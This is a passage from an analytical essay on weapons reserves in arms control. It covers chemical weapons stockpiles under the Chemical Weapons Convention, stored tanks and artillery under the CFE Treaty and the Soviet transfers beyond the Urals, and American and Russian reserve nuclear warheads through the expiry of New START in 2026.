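| American offer, 1989 | 2 per cent, unless all capable states had signed | Allowed while chemical weapons existed |
| US-Soviet agreement, 1990 | 500 tonnes each, unless a conference voted to destroy them | The United States kept the right |
| Bush's statement, 1991 | None | Given up once the treaty took effect |
| Convention, 1992 | No weapons, but up to one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals | Banned |

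The one tonne is for research, medicine and protective work such as testing gas masks. It is a thousandth of the threshold for military significance in the French study. Civilian industry is a far larger potential source of weapons, since factories that make insecticides can also make related nerve agents. Molander thought nobody could monitor all of it. Members therefore gave up their stockpiles but kept much of the capacity to make new ones, although they would also need shells or bombs and trained troops.

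Challenge inspections were meant to catch any government that hid chemical weapons. Governments worried that inspectors would see unrelated secrets, and Britain tested ways to prevent this. *Inspections on Request* (Cooper, 1990) describes one exercise in which inspectors visited an air force base that stored nuclear weapons. The hosts let them choose 20 per cent of the bunkers to enter and covered sensitive equipment inside. Because the hosts could not predict which bunkers the inspectors would choose, they could not have relied on hiding chemical weapons in the others. The Convention uses a similar system of managed access, and its executive council can stop a challenge inspection only by a three-quarters vote.

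Members that suffer a chemical attack can seek sanctions and help from other members, and they can retaliate with other weapons. Critics thought this was not enough. The Heritage Foundation's *Four Principles for Curtailing The Proliferation of Biological and Chemical Arms*, published in August 1991, urged Bush to reverse his decision, arguing that it left the country exposed to chemical attack. Another Heritage Foundation paper noted that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty already treated the United States as an exception and called for the same treatment for chemical weapons.

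### Destruction and its failures

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997. Eight states declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, of which Russia had about 40,000 and the United States about 28,000. Destruction went much more slowly than planned. By August 2007, members had destroyed 24,000 tonnes, or about a third, according to Reaching Critical Will (2007), a disarmament group. The Convention allowed extensions until 2012, but Russia did not finish until 2017. The United States destroyed its last declared weapon in July 2023 in Kentucky, at a depot where local opposition to an incinerator was already strong in 1991. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections, then confirmed that all declared stocks were gone.

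When the 2012 deadline passed, the United States still had about a tenth of its original stock, more than five times the 500 tonnes it had wanted to keep. Some governments complained, but none left the Convention over it. The remaining weapons were under inspection and awaiting destruction, and the United States had promised never to use them. This suggests that the objection in 1990 was mainly to a permanent right to keep weapons that others had to renounce, more than to the weapons themselves.

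Other members broke the rules outright. Syria joined in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes, which other countries helped to destroy. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017 and chlorine again in 2018. The United States launched cruise missiles at a Syrian air base in 2017 and struck again with Britain and France in 2018. Conventional retaliation did not reliably deter Syria, since the 2018 attack came after the first American strike. A chemical reserve might not have done better, because the American government had been unwilling to use gas even against Iraq.

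Russia declared no Novichok, a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed. In 2018 somebody used one to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. Such an attack needs only a tiny amount, which could escape inspectors looking for military stockpiles, and keeping a reserve to match it would make little sense. Governments requested no challenge inspections in the Convention's first 25 years, so these inspections have had no real test.

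### Who could do without a reserve

The 1989 proposal described the reserve as temporary, but the condition for giving it up has still not been met. In 1991, American naval intelligence judged that 14 countries outside the two Cold War alliances had a chemical weapons capability, including Egypt, Israel and North Korea. Egypt and North Korea have never signed the Convention, and Israel has signed but not ratified it. Under the original terms, the United States could therefore still hold its 2 per cent.

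The Chemical Weapons Convention is strong evidence against the claim that states will accept deep cuts only if they are allowed to keep a reserve. The United States and Russia gave up more than 90 per cent of the world's declared chemical weapons, though both had nuclear weapons and large conventional forces. South Korea, which has never publicly acknowledged its stockpile, reportedly finished destroying it in 2008 even though North Korea had not joined the Convention. South Korea, however, had American protection.

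States without such protection were more reluctant. The General Accounting Office reported in 1991 that some states were not expected to join while their neighbours had nuclear weapons. In June of that year, Egypt's ambassador complained that important states with nuclear programmes had stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty while others had given up the nuclear option. A government in that position could keep chemical weapons as insurance against a stronger neighbour.

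The reassurance argument may therefore hold in a weaker form, in which a state wants some insurance but can rely on a different weapon from the one it is giving up. American policy fits that version. Three years after Bush gave up the chemical reserve, the United States formally adopted a reserve of nuclear warheads, which it could not back up with a stronger weapon.

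## Tanks and artillery in storage under the treaty on conventional forces in Europe

The United States could give up its chemical reserve partly because it had strong conventional forces to fall back on. European governments had just agreed to limit conventional forces too, but they allowed reserves under inspection. The 16 members of NATO and the six members of the Warsaw Pact signed the *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1990), or CFE Treaty, in Paris on 19 November 1990. It capped tanks, other armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. The aim, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2022), was to make surprise attacks and large offensives harder for both blocs.

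During the negotiations, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where the limits would not apply. The treaty's detailed rules therefore covered only a modest reserve, while a much larger one was under almost no rules.

### Fences, gates and 42 days' notice

Each alliance could keep 20,000 tanks in the treaty area, with at most 16,500 of them in active units. The rest had to go into "designated permanent storage sites". The treaty text published by the Federation of American Scientists sets out similar rules for armoured vehicles and artillery.

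| Limits for each alliance | Total | In active units | Left for storage | Most that could be out of storage at once, after notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 20,000 | 16,500 | 3,500 | 550 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 27,300 | 2,700 | 1,000 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 17,000 | 3,000 | 300 |

Each member had to tell all the others where its storage sites were and how many weapons of each type each site held. A site needed a continuous fence at least 1.5 metres high, with no more than three gates for equipment. It could not contain firing ranges, training areas or active units, and only guards, operators and maintenance staff could work there. Weapons stored anywhere else counted as active, so a government had nothing to gain from an undeclared depot unless it meant to cheat.

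To take weapons out of storage, the owner had to give the other members 42 days' notice, stating the numbers, dates, destination and purpose. It then had to return them within 42 days, unless they were going to a factory for rebuilding. For repairs and maintenance, it could remove up to 10 per cent of each category at a site or ten items, whichever was less, without notice.

The rules for this monitored storage made a large removal easy to recognise, although the required fence would not stop a tank. Tanks leaving an ordinary depot might be going to an exercise, for repair or to war. Under the treaty, an alliance that removed more than 550 stored tanks, or gave no notice, was in violation whatever its intentions, so other governments could respond without first agreeing on its motives. An open breakout would therefore begin with a clear breach of the treaty, while a hidden build-up would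 have to get past the inspectors.

The *Protocol on Inspection* required treaty members to open their storage sites to inspection. Inspectors gave at least 36 hours' notice before arriving in a country, but they did not have to name the site until after they arrived. A team of up to nine people could spend 48 hours there with cameras and binoculars. The team could enter any building that normally held tanks or artillery, although the host could close buildings with doors no more than two metres wide, which are too narrow for a tank. Treaty members could also ask to search any other area of up to 65 square kilometres, but the host could refuse these challenge inspections if it offered reasonable assurance that the area held no limited weapons.

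The treaty required each state to accept inspections of 20 per cent of its listed units and sites in the first 120 days, then 10 per cent in each of the next three years. After another 120-day period at 20 per cent, the permanent rate was 15 per cent a year. If inspectors chose sites at random at that rate, they would reach any particular depot about once in seven years. They were therefore unlikely to be present when a breakout began, and governments had to rely mainly on satellites to detect one. The treaty banned members from interfering with satellites or hiding weapons from them. Inspectors helped mainly by checking the declared numbers, which gave analysts a reliable baseline to compare with the images.

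Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary, told the Senate that the treaty would help guarantee enough warning for the allies to respond "by reconstituting our own forces", in testimony reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections and Verification*. Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, told reporters that a Soviet attempt to rebuild would be so slow and conspicuous that a surprise attack had become virtually impossible, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990).

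### Did the storage allowance help the two sides agree?

NATO had opened the talks by proposing that each side keep 20,000 tanks, 28,000 armoured vehicles and 16,500 pieces of artillery. The final limits on active equipment were lower than this for tanks and armoured vehicles and slightly higher for artillery. The limits including storage matched the proposal for tanks and exceeded it for the other two. Storage may therefore have let negotiators combine tight limits on ready forces with more generous limits on what each side owned, but this does not prove that either side would otherwise have refused to sign.

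The allowance was also convenient for NATO because the United States already kept equipment in European depots for troops who would fly in during a crisis. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The CFE Treaty* (1991) noted that NATO could meet its storage requirement without major changes to these depots.

The storage rules later became a burden for Russia. The treaty set separate limits for the northern and southern flanks of the area it covered, and after the Soviet Union broke up, Russia could keep only 700 active tanks in its two flank districts, plus 600 in storage. Russia had accepted these limits when it expected to face NATO, but found them too tight once it worried more about its southern border. In June 1993 its defence minister, Pavel Grachev, declared that the flank limits had to change. The general staff wanted to exempt 400 tanks, 2,420 armoured vehicles and 820 pieces of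 artillery so that it could field another mechanised division. In 1996 the members agreed to shrink the flank zone.

### 57,000 weapons beyond the Urals

On 14 June 1991 a Soviet diplomat told the treaty's members what weapons the Soviet Union had moved east between January 1989 and the day the treaty was signed. The *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) also includes a pledge to destroy weapons or convert them to civilian use by the end of 1995.

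| Soviet weapons beyond the Urals | Moved there | Given to eastern units | Stored | Pledged for destruction or conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 16,400 | 8,000 | 8,400 | 6,000 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 15,900 | 11,200 | 4,700 | 1,500 |
| Artillery | 25,000 | 1,600 | 16,400, plus 7,000 for replacement and repair | 7,000 |

The Soviet count comes to 57,300 weapons in all. Joseph Biden, presiding at a Senate hearing in July 1991, put the number at about 75,000. Even by the Soviet count, more than twice as many tanks were stored beyond the Urals as the whole Warsaw Pact was allowed to store inside the treaty area, and more than five times as much artillery.

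According to the Senate committee, Moscow moved the weapons partly because it had announced cuts of its own and had agreed with Hungary, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Germany to withdraw its troops, and partly because the Soviet military wanted to avoid having to destroy them. In November 1990 the Soviet Union declared 20,694 tanks in the treaty area. Its limit was 13,150, so it had to remove about 7,500. If the 16,400 tanks had stayed, it would have had to remove about 24,000. American officials had told the committee to expect the destruction of some 100,000 Soviet weapons of all kinds, but the treaty required it to destroy only about 23,000.

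None of this broke the treaty, which no country had signed at the time. In March 1991 a British minister, Douglas Hogg, told Parliament that the move was not illegal but had created "a potentially threatening stockpile just outside the area" (Hansard, 1991).

### The quarrel over ratification

Western governments had some warning of the transfers. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, wrote to his American counterpart about them in October 1990, and a Soviet general described many of them at the Pentagon. The figures still came as a shock when the members exchanged data in Vienna on 18 November, the day before the signing. According to a Federation of American Scientists history of the treaty, American officials thought the Soviet figures were 20,000 to 40,000 weapons too low. The number of Soviet units and sites open to inspection had also fallen from about 1,500 to fewer than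 1,000.

Within weeks, diplomats found a smaller problem that proved harder to settle. The Soviet military had assigned three army divisions to the naval infantry and given more tanks and guns to a new coastal defence force, then argued that the treaty did not cover naval units. The dispute involved only 3,738 weapons, but accepting the argument would have let any member escape the limits by relabelling army units as naval. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security*, the members suspended ratification until they could resolve the dispute. In May 1991 Gorbachev sent his chief of general staff, Mikhail Moiseyev, to Washington with orders not to return without a solution.

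In the settlement of 14 June 1991, the Soviet Union agreed to cut its forces by the number of weapons it had given to naval units. It also promised not to use the weapons beyond the Urals as a strategic reserve or store them in complete sets for military formations, which would have made it easier to send them back to Europe quickly. NATO's depots in Europe held equipment in such sets, but those depots were inside the treaty area and under inspection.

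Czechoslovakia ratified the treaty in July 1991, and most other governments prepared to follow that autumn. The transfers probably helped Soviet generals accept the treaty, because they had already moved much of the equipment they wanted to keep. The evidence for this is indirect, since no Soviet official said that the generals would otherwise have blocked it. The evidence that the transfers made ratification harder is more direct, because the Senate committee listed them among the disputes that delayed it in every member state. The naval dispute also delayed ratification, and the sources do not show how long the transfers alone would have done so.

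Before the signing, the Heritage Foundation complained in *Moscow's Actions Jeopardize Conventional Arms Control* that Moscow would destroy less than half of the weapons originally expected. American senators disagreed about how much the transfers mattered. Jesse Helms told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the Soviets had "spirited away" thousands of vehicles and would be "all set if Brezhnev rises again". Biden thought it would be "morbid self-flagellation" to dwell on weapons that were leaving Eastern Europe, although he agreed that the Soviet pledge might be legally insufficient.

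### What became of the pledge

The pledge to destroy 14,500 weapons was weaker than the rules inside the treaty area. No inspectors would check the destruction, and Moscow promised only "sufficient visible evidence" of it. The pledge also did not require the 14,500 to come from the weapons that had just arrived, so the military could scrap old tanks that had been beyond the Urals for years and keep the better ones from Europe.

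Russia, which took over the commitment, destroyed little in the first three years. Six weeks before the deadline, General Dmitri Kharchenko announced that Russia could not afford to finish on time. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he told the other members not to worry because weather and neglect had made the stored weapons effectively useless. In 1996 the members accepted a new deadline of 2000. Russia agreed to let foreign experts inspect, at their own expense, the tanks and armoured vehicles it had left outside with their hatches and engine covers open so that rain and snow would ruin them.

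Russia missed that date too. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Finishes Destroying Tanks* explains that NATO let Russia temporarily count up to 2,300 armoured vehicles in place of tanks, but still held it to the full 6,000 tanks, which it eventually destroyed. The unregulated reserve did shrink, but it took years longer than Russia had promised, and the other members could do little to hurry it. The treaty allowed a member to withdraw, on 150 days' notice, if another state's build-up outside the limits threatened the balance in Europe. Withdrawal would have been a drastic response to slow scrapping in Siberia, and no member withdrew on those grounds.

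### From suspension to the war in Ukraine

Russia suspended its participation in December 2007. It objected to NATO's expansion and to NATO members' failure to ratify the treaty's 1999 revision, which they refused to do until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova. Russia also wanted to remove the flank limits, so the dispute was partly about where it could keep active and stored weapons on its own territory, but not about the depots beyond the Urals.

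From then on Russia sent no data and accepted no inspections under the treaty. It stopped attending the members' meetings in 2015, and Wilcox (2020), in *The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, dates its abandonment of the treaty to that year. Its formal withdrawal took effect in November 2023, and NATO's members then suspended the treaty.

If Russia had stopped observing the treaty in 2007 in order to bring its eastern reserves back to Europe, it would probably have moved them soon afterwards. It drew heavily on its depots only after launching the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. It began the invasion with active units and brought in stored tanks later to replace losses. Within a few months, Russian trains were carrying T-62s, a design from the early 1960s, towards the front.

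Outsiders have tracked Russia's depots on commercial satellite images. In June 2026 an analyst known as Jompy counted 2,088 tanks at nine storage sites, according to Lrytas' *Analitiko kirtis Maskvai* (2026). The total included T-54s, T-55s and T-62s, and the analyst thought that far fewer were usable. Perković (2026), in *Satelitske snimke razotkrile stanje u ruskim skladištima*, reported that Russia had only a third of its usable tanks left and that the Omsktransmash plant, which refurbishes them, faced a critical 12 months. Palle Ydstebø, a Norwegian lieutenant colonel interviewed in Johnsen's *Nye satellittbilder viser hvor mye Russlands tankreserve har krympet* (2026), considered the old Soviet army spent.

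If those estimates are right, Russia took more than four years to use about two-thirds of its usable reserve, even though it was fighting a major war. It could send the best-preserved tanks quickly, but the others had to wait for factories with limited capacity. Kharchenko was wrong that the weather had made the stores useless, but it had probably slowed their return to service. Some of these tanks probably came from Europe in 1989 and 1990, but nobody has traced which ones.

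Critics in 1990 feared that the eastern tanks would suddenly return to Europe, but the tanks proved useful in a long war instead. A country without such depots would have had to replace its losses from new production alone, and might have had to stop sooner. In the earlier worked example's terms, Russia's reserve had a low loading rate but a large total, so it was much more useful for sustaining years of fighting than for a dash.

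### Regulated storage and the depots next door

Some depots are filling again. The 22nd Central Tank Reserve Base at Buy, north-east of Moscow, had largely emptied during the war. Between October 2025 and October 2026 it received new T-90M tanks and BTR-82A armoured vehicles, some of them straight from the factory, according to InternetUA's *Росія накопичує танки та бронетехніку поблизу кордонів НАТО* (2026), which draws on an investigation by Radio Svoboda, the Russian service of Radio Free Europe. Mark Krutov of Radio Free Europe compared images of the 349th Central Tank Storage Base in Siberia from September 2025 and December 2026 and saw up to 300 new tanks and infantry fighting vehicles. *Russia Is Stockpiling Armored Vehicles* (Axe, 2026) reports that Russia now has more vehicles than it had five years ago, despite its losses, but that the reason for the stockpiling is less clear.

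The new vehicles might be insurance against a Ukrainian or NATO attack, or preparation for another war. Buy is about 500 kilometres from Latvia and Estonia, so their governments cannot safely assume the vehicles are only insurance. Because the base is west of the Urals, Russia would have to report how many vehicles of each type it held, count them against its limits and admit inspectors if the treaty were still in force. Russia would also have to keep the vehicles behind the fence or announce their removal six weeks ahead. Analysts instead have to work from satellite images, which are often too poor to identify the vehicles. The treaty would not settle what Russia intends, but Russia's neighbours would at least know what the base normally held and could treat any unannounced removal as a warning.

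The Siberian base, on the other hand, would be as unregulated under the treaty as it is today. The 1990 limits stopped at the Urals, and the Soviet Union had almost two years to move its weapons across that line before the limits applied. The Senate committee thought the only practical alternative would have been to finish the negotiations faster. The negotiating states could also have agreed at the start to count every weapon that was in the area when talks began, wherever it went afterwards, though Moscow might well have refused. Distance and neglect partly made up for the lack of rules, because worn-out tanks thousands of kilometres away cannot start a surprise attack. But that protection depended on Russia letting its reserve decay, and Russia is now filling its depots with new vehicles.

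## American and Russian reserve warheads from 1991 to 2026

The CFE Treaty counted stored tanks and restricted their removal from storage, but the treaties that cut American and Russian nuclear forces in the same years did not limit stored warheads. They limited missiles, bombers and the warheads on them, and each government could keep the warheads it removed. Since New START expired on 5 February 2026, no treaty has stopped either country from putting those warheads back.

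### Removing warheads and keeping the missiles

START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1991, allowed each side 6,000 deployed strategic (long-range) warheads. START II, signed in January 1993, would have lowered the limit to 3,500 and banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead. In its 1994 Nuclear Posture Review, the Clinton administration had to plan for these cuts before the Russian parliament had approved START II and while American officials feared that reform in Russia might fail.

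Under the review's plan, the United States would remove warheads and keep most of the missiles. The navy would keep 14 submarines, each with 24 Trident missiles, and load five warheads on missiles that could carry eight. The air force would keep 450 to 500 Minuteman III missiles and load one warhead on each instead of three. The missiles already in service would then have room for 1,900 to 2,000 more warheads, and the Pentagon would store enough warheads to fill that space.

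| | Total American stockpile | Deployed | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 19,008 | 10,563 (START I count for 1990) | about 8,400, many of them short-range weapons in service |
| 2001 | 10,526 | 5,949 (START I count) | about 4,600 |
| 2009 | 5,113 | 1,968 (count under a 2002 treaty) | about 3,100 |
| 2014 | 4,717 | 1,585 (New START count) | about 3,100 |
| 2026 | about 3,700 | about 1,770 (outside estimate) | about 1,930 |

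The totals up to 2014 are official, but the other columns are only roughly comparable because the counting rules changed. New START counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. The 2026 estimate, from *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), includes 300 weapons at bomber bases and 100 bombs in Europe. The last American figure published under the treaty's rules was 1,419, in March 2023. The table omits about 1,342 retired warheads that are still intact. The United States dismantled more than 1,000 warheads a year in the 1990s but only 69 in 2023.

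Russia's reserve has a different make-up. In *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate that Russia has a stockpile of about 4,400 warheads, made up of 1,796 strategic warheads in service, 810 strategic warheads in storage and 1,794 warheads for short-range weapons. Russia is thought to keep most of the short-range warheads in depots too. American officials worry about these short-range warheads, while Russian officials worry about the American strategic reserve.

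### What senators wanted in return for cuts

The American stockpile fell by about 80 per cent between 1991 and 2026, so keeping warheads in reserve did not prevent deep cuts. It made them possible only if sceptics in Washington demanded a reserve as a condition for accepting the cuts.

The Senate approved START II in January 1996, 87 to 4. Its resolution committed the United States to maintaining its weapons laboratories, its capacity to make warheads and its ability to resume nuclear testing. Congress later barred the Pentagon from cutting missiles and bombers below START I levels until START II took effect, which never happened. Senators evidently wanted to be able to stop or reverse the cuts. They set no minimum number of stored warheads, but with more than 10,000 in the stockpile they had little reason to.

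Supporters of New START used the reserve as an argument for the treaty. William Perry, who had been defence secretary during the 1994 review, told the Senate in April 2010 that the United States could rapidly upload thousands of warheads. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, also kept room for a return to higher numbers. According to *Is 720 the new 700?* (Lewis, 2010), they recommended up to 420 land-based missiles, 240 submarine missiles and 60 bombers, 20 more in total than the treaty allowed. The Pentagon eventually settled on 400 land-based missiles and kept 50 empty silos in working order. The navy closed four launch tubes on each submarine and did not retire any boats.

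Republican senators also asked for more money for the nuclear weapons complex, the laboratories and factories that maintain warheads. Before the December 2010 vote on New START, the Obama administration raised its ten-year plan for the complex to about $85 billion. The Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26, but Jon Kyl of Arizona, who had led the demand for the money, voted against it. Dallas Boyd, a policy analyst, suggests in *Hedging Nuclear Deterrence* (2014) that the Republicans may have wanted to make future cuts more expensive, or to protect the nuclear establishment while abolition was in fashion.

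By 2014 the United States had slowed its modernisation programme and postponed new buildings by several years, but it still met the New START limits before the 2018 deadline. The 2010 pledge therefore looks more like a concession to win some votes than a condition of the lower limit. The stored warheads may have been what reassured the military, since New START did not limit them.

But the reserve was also much larger than reassurance required. In 2004 President George W. Bush ordered the stockpile cut by almost half, and it fell from 10,027 warheads in 2003 to 5,113 in 2009. A 2002 treaty with Russia required cuts in deployed warheads but let the United States store the warheads it removed. The nondeployed stockpile shrank anyway, from about 4,600 warheads in 2001 to about 3,100 in 2009, and Russia gave nothing specific in return. The Bush administration promised a stronger production complex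 as a partial substitute, so the military did not give up all of its insurance.

### Cuts without a large reserve

The largest one-year cut came from an exchange of promises. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home and destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take tactical nuclear weapons off its ships. Gorbachev made similar pledges eight days later. The American stockpile fell by 5,300 warheads in the year to September 1992. Neither government demanded inspections, and Bush did not ask to keep a stock of nuclear artillery shells in case the Soviets cheated.

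Both countries still had about 10,000 strategic warheads, so they could make large cuts to their short-range ones. Washington also had an urgent motive, because the Soviet Union was breaking up and its weapons were spread across several republics. Some of the American weapons did go into reserve, since the navy stored its nuclear Tomahawk cruise missiles for about two more decades. The United States had made a similar decision on chemical weapons four months earlier, giving up one kind of insurance because it had another. Because the short-range cuts were not inspected, outsiders still cannot check how many of these warheads Russia kept.

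Britain, which had American protection through NATO, cut further without a large reserve. It retired its last nuclear bombs in 1998 and has relied on submarines since. In 2010 it said it had no more than 225 warheads, with no more than 160 available for use, so at most 65 or so were spares or in maintenance. No treaty had required any of these cuts.

A state without a reserve has to make more warheads if it later decides it wants a larger stockpile, as Britain did in 2021 when it raised its ceiling to 260 warheads. In *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) did not think the stockpile had grown in 2025, though they expect it to grow later. Making more warheads takes years, which gives rivals warning but also delays the state's own buildup.

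### Russian complaints about upload

Upload was one of several reasons Russian politicians disliked START II. Under the treaty, the United States would mostly remove warheads from missiles it kept, while Russia would have to destroy its heaviest missiles, which carried ten warheads each, and would have fewer left to reload. Critics in the Duma, the lower house of parliament, complained that the United States could return to high numbers much faster than Russia, an ability they called America's "return potential". In terms of the earlier worked example, the treaty would have given the United States a reserve and left Russia with only a small one.

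In March 1997, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin responded to the complaint by agreeing at Helsinki that a START III treaty should include measures to destroy strategic warheads and to prevent a rapid increase in their number. They never negotiated the treaty.

Upload helped to make START II unpopular, but other disputes did more to delay it. The Duma put off a vote after American air strikes on Iraq in December 1998, and again when NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999, just after admitting three former Warsaw Pact members. When the Duma approved the treaty in April 2000, it attached conditions about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences. Russia abandoned START II on 14 June 2002 because the United States had left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty the day before.

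Russia raised upload again in 2002, when the two countries were negotiating a limit of 1,700 to 2,200 deployed warheads. Its foreign ministry wanted to make the cuts irreversible by destroying warheads, but the Bush administration wanted to store them and prevailed. According to *Deterrence Requirements and Low-Cost Nuclear Upload Options* (Payne and Schneider, 2025), the Moscow Treaty deliberately left missiles and bombers unlimited so that the United States could respond quickly to unfavorable developments. Russia signed anyway, probably because it could not afford to keep a much larger force.

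In the New START talks, the two governments argued about launchers. In July 2009 they announced that the limit would be between 500 and 1,100, with Russia favouring the low end. A low limit would have left America fewer places to put its stored warheads. It would also have suited Russia because Russia had fewer launchers, so fear of upload may not have been its only reason for wanting a low limit. When the Duma ratified the treaty, its strongest reservations again concerned missile defence.

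Russia's clearest complaint about upload came after New START was in force. The United States had met its limits partly by closing 56 submarine launch tubes and converting 41 B-52 bombers to carry only conventional weapons, and Russia said it could not confirm that the changes were permanent. In a 2018 letter described in TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*, Russian officials said the Americans had removed a switch and a connection box from the bombers, fitted a plate over the gap and capped some wires. Russia was still complaining in July 2026, when its envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, told the Russian state news agency Sputnik that the United States had unlawfully left several dozen launchers out of the count.

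The Russians had a point. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control specialist, said in a podcast with Aaron Stein, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026), that the navy's method of closing the tubes had looked fairly reversible when he checked. An analyst quoted by TWZ thought the air force could restore the bombers fairly easily.

Yet when Putin suspended Russian participation in New START in February 2023, he blamed Western support for Ukraine, not upload. The complaints about upload were sincere enough to recur for 25 years and probably made each agreement harder to reach, but none of them caused a treaty to fail.

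### Replacing stored warheads with factories

If stored warheads alarm Russia, the United States could keep fewer of them and rely on its ability to make more. The Bush administration proposed this in 2002, calling it "responsive infrastructure", and the Obama administration's 2010 review took it up as a way to shrink the reserve. Deterrence would depend only partly on the ability to rebuild, since the deployed weapons would remain.

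Boyd thought in 2014 that officials had never clearly explained the idea. Linton Brooks, who ran the agency responsible for American warheads, made one of the few attempts to set targets when he gave Congress a timetable in 2004. Boyd doubted most of the timetable.

| Task | Brooks's target | Boyd's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a fault in the stockpile | 1 year | Finding a solution is the quick part; technicians then have to service warheads spread among silos, submarines and bombers |
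| Adapt an existing warhead | 18 months | One bomb took almost two years in the 1990s, when the complex was stronger |
| Design and produce a new warhead | 3 to 4 years | The government had not done it since the Cold War, and a replacement core for an existing warhead took 11 years |
| Prepare an underground test | 18 months | The actual readiness time was two to three years |

The main bottleneck was making plutonium cores, known as pits. In 2014, the Los Alamos laboratory had recently been making about ten a year, but the requirement was 50 to 80. *Restrain and Hedge* (Bowen 2026) shows that little had changed. The government now wants 80 a year by 2030, but one of the two plants it is counting on will probably not start production until 2035. Even at 80 a year, the United States would need 24 years to make as many pits as it has warheads in reserve.

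Boyd also raises two objections familiar from the debate over virtual arsenals, that rebuilding in a crisis could provoke a rival and that plants are easy targets. Allies reassured by American bombs on their soil might be less reassured by a factory in New Mexico. The factories would also need inspection to avoid Russian suspicion, but existing treaties gave inspectors access only to the forces that carry warheads. Boyd saw a contradiction in the government trying to persuade the world that it wanted fewer nuclear weapons while improving its ability to make them quickly.

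He also asked whether the United States should cut its reserve alone. American officials had often treated their stored strategic warheads as a counterweight to Russia's larger number of short-range ones. If so, the reserve had become a bargaining chip, and giving it up for a promise to build factories later would weaken the American position.

Boyd also doubted that the stored warheads would be useful in responding to sudden danger. He thought Perry and others had exaggerated how fast the military could load them, given its limited numbers of trained people, vehicles and tools. According to a Pentagon handbook he cites, some of the inactive warheads would take six to 24 months to return to service, and the rest would take two to five years. In 1962, by contrast, President Kennedy told the public about Soviet missiles in Cuba a week after American aircraft had photographed them. Boyd thought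 the United States would probably also respond too late to a rival's secret buildup unless it discovered the buildup very early.

That last point is too pessimistic about reserves. A warhead that takes two years to return to service is useless in a crisis, but for a country that can make only ten pits a year, it is still the fastest way to answer a long build-up. Slow loading also makes an open breakout less dangerous, except with bombers, which crews can arm in days. The American reserve in 2014 was therefore insurance against threats that developed over years rather than weeks, which differs from what Perry told the Senate. Boyd himself did not reject the hedge, but left open whether stored warheads, factories or some mixture would work best.

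### The end of New START

On 22 September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for a year after it expired, which President Trump called a good idea. According to Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, Russia had still received no formal answer on 4 February 2026, the day before the treaty ended. Trump then wrote that American experts should work on a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". Negotiators in Abu Dhabi had reportedly discussed an informal understanding to observe the limits for six months. The Kremlin's spokesman confirmed the discussions, but American officials did not.

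On 11 February the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would observe the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. Sources differ on whether Washington has refused Russia's offer. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, called New START a bad deal, which Kristensen and colleagues treat as a rejection. Jeffrey Lewis wrote in November that Washington had never formally answered, and that ignoring the proposal had offended the Russians more than a refusal would have.

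The administration argued that Russia had already stopped observing the treaty. Secretary of State Marco Rubio, quoted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank that favours larger American nuclear forces, said that Russia had stopped implementing it in 2023 after flouting it for years. Former officials disagreed about an extension. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, told senators that with an extra year the country could prepare, possibly including work on uploading warheads, without facing a rapid Russian upload at the same time. Charles Richard, a retired admiral who had commanded American nuclear forces, opposed any extension that did not restore verification.

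American officials also started to speak openly about the reserve. The day after the treaty ended, Thomas DiNanno, the undersecretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that the United States had non-deployed weapons that the president could use to respond to new threats. He called Russia's advantage in tactical weapons "intolerable". DiNanno presented the reserve as a way to exceed limits, whereas officials in 2010 had defended it to the Senate as a reason to accept them.

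Congress had already been preparing for this. Its defence act for 2024 ordered a plan to load more warheads faster onto land-based missiles at their three bases. The act for 2025 restricted the Air Force Secretary's travel budget until the plan arrived. It also asked for plans to deploy 450 land-based missiles instead of 400, and allowed the air force to make its converted B-52s nuclear-capable again once New START had expired. The act for 2026 was milder, but it repeated a demand for briefings on the advice of a 2023 commission, which had urged planning to load more warheads.

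These laws weaken Boyd's view that loading the reserve is too slow to alarm anyone, because faster loading would help a country quickly and openly exceed arms limits as well as respond to cheating.

### Whether either side has uploaded

As of late November 2026, neither the United States nor Russia had announced an increase in its deployed warheads, and no public source had reported one. The evidence is better for some weapons than for others.

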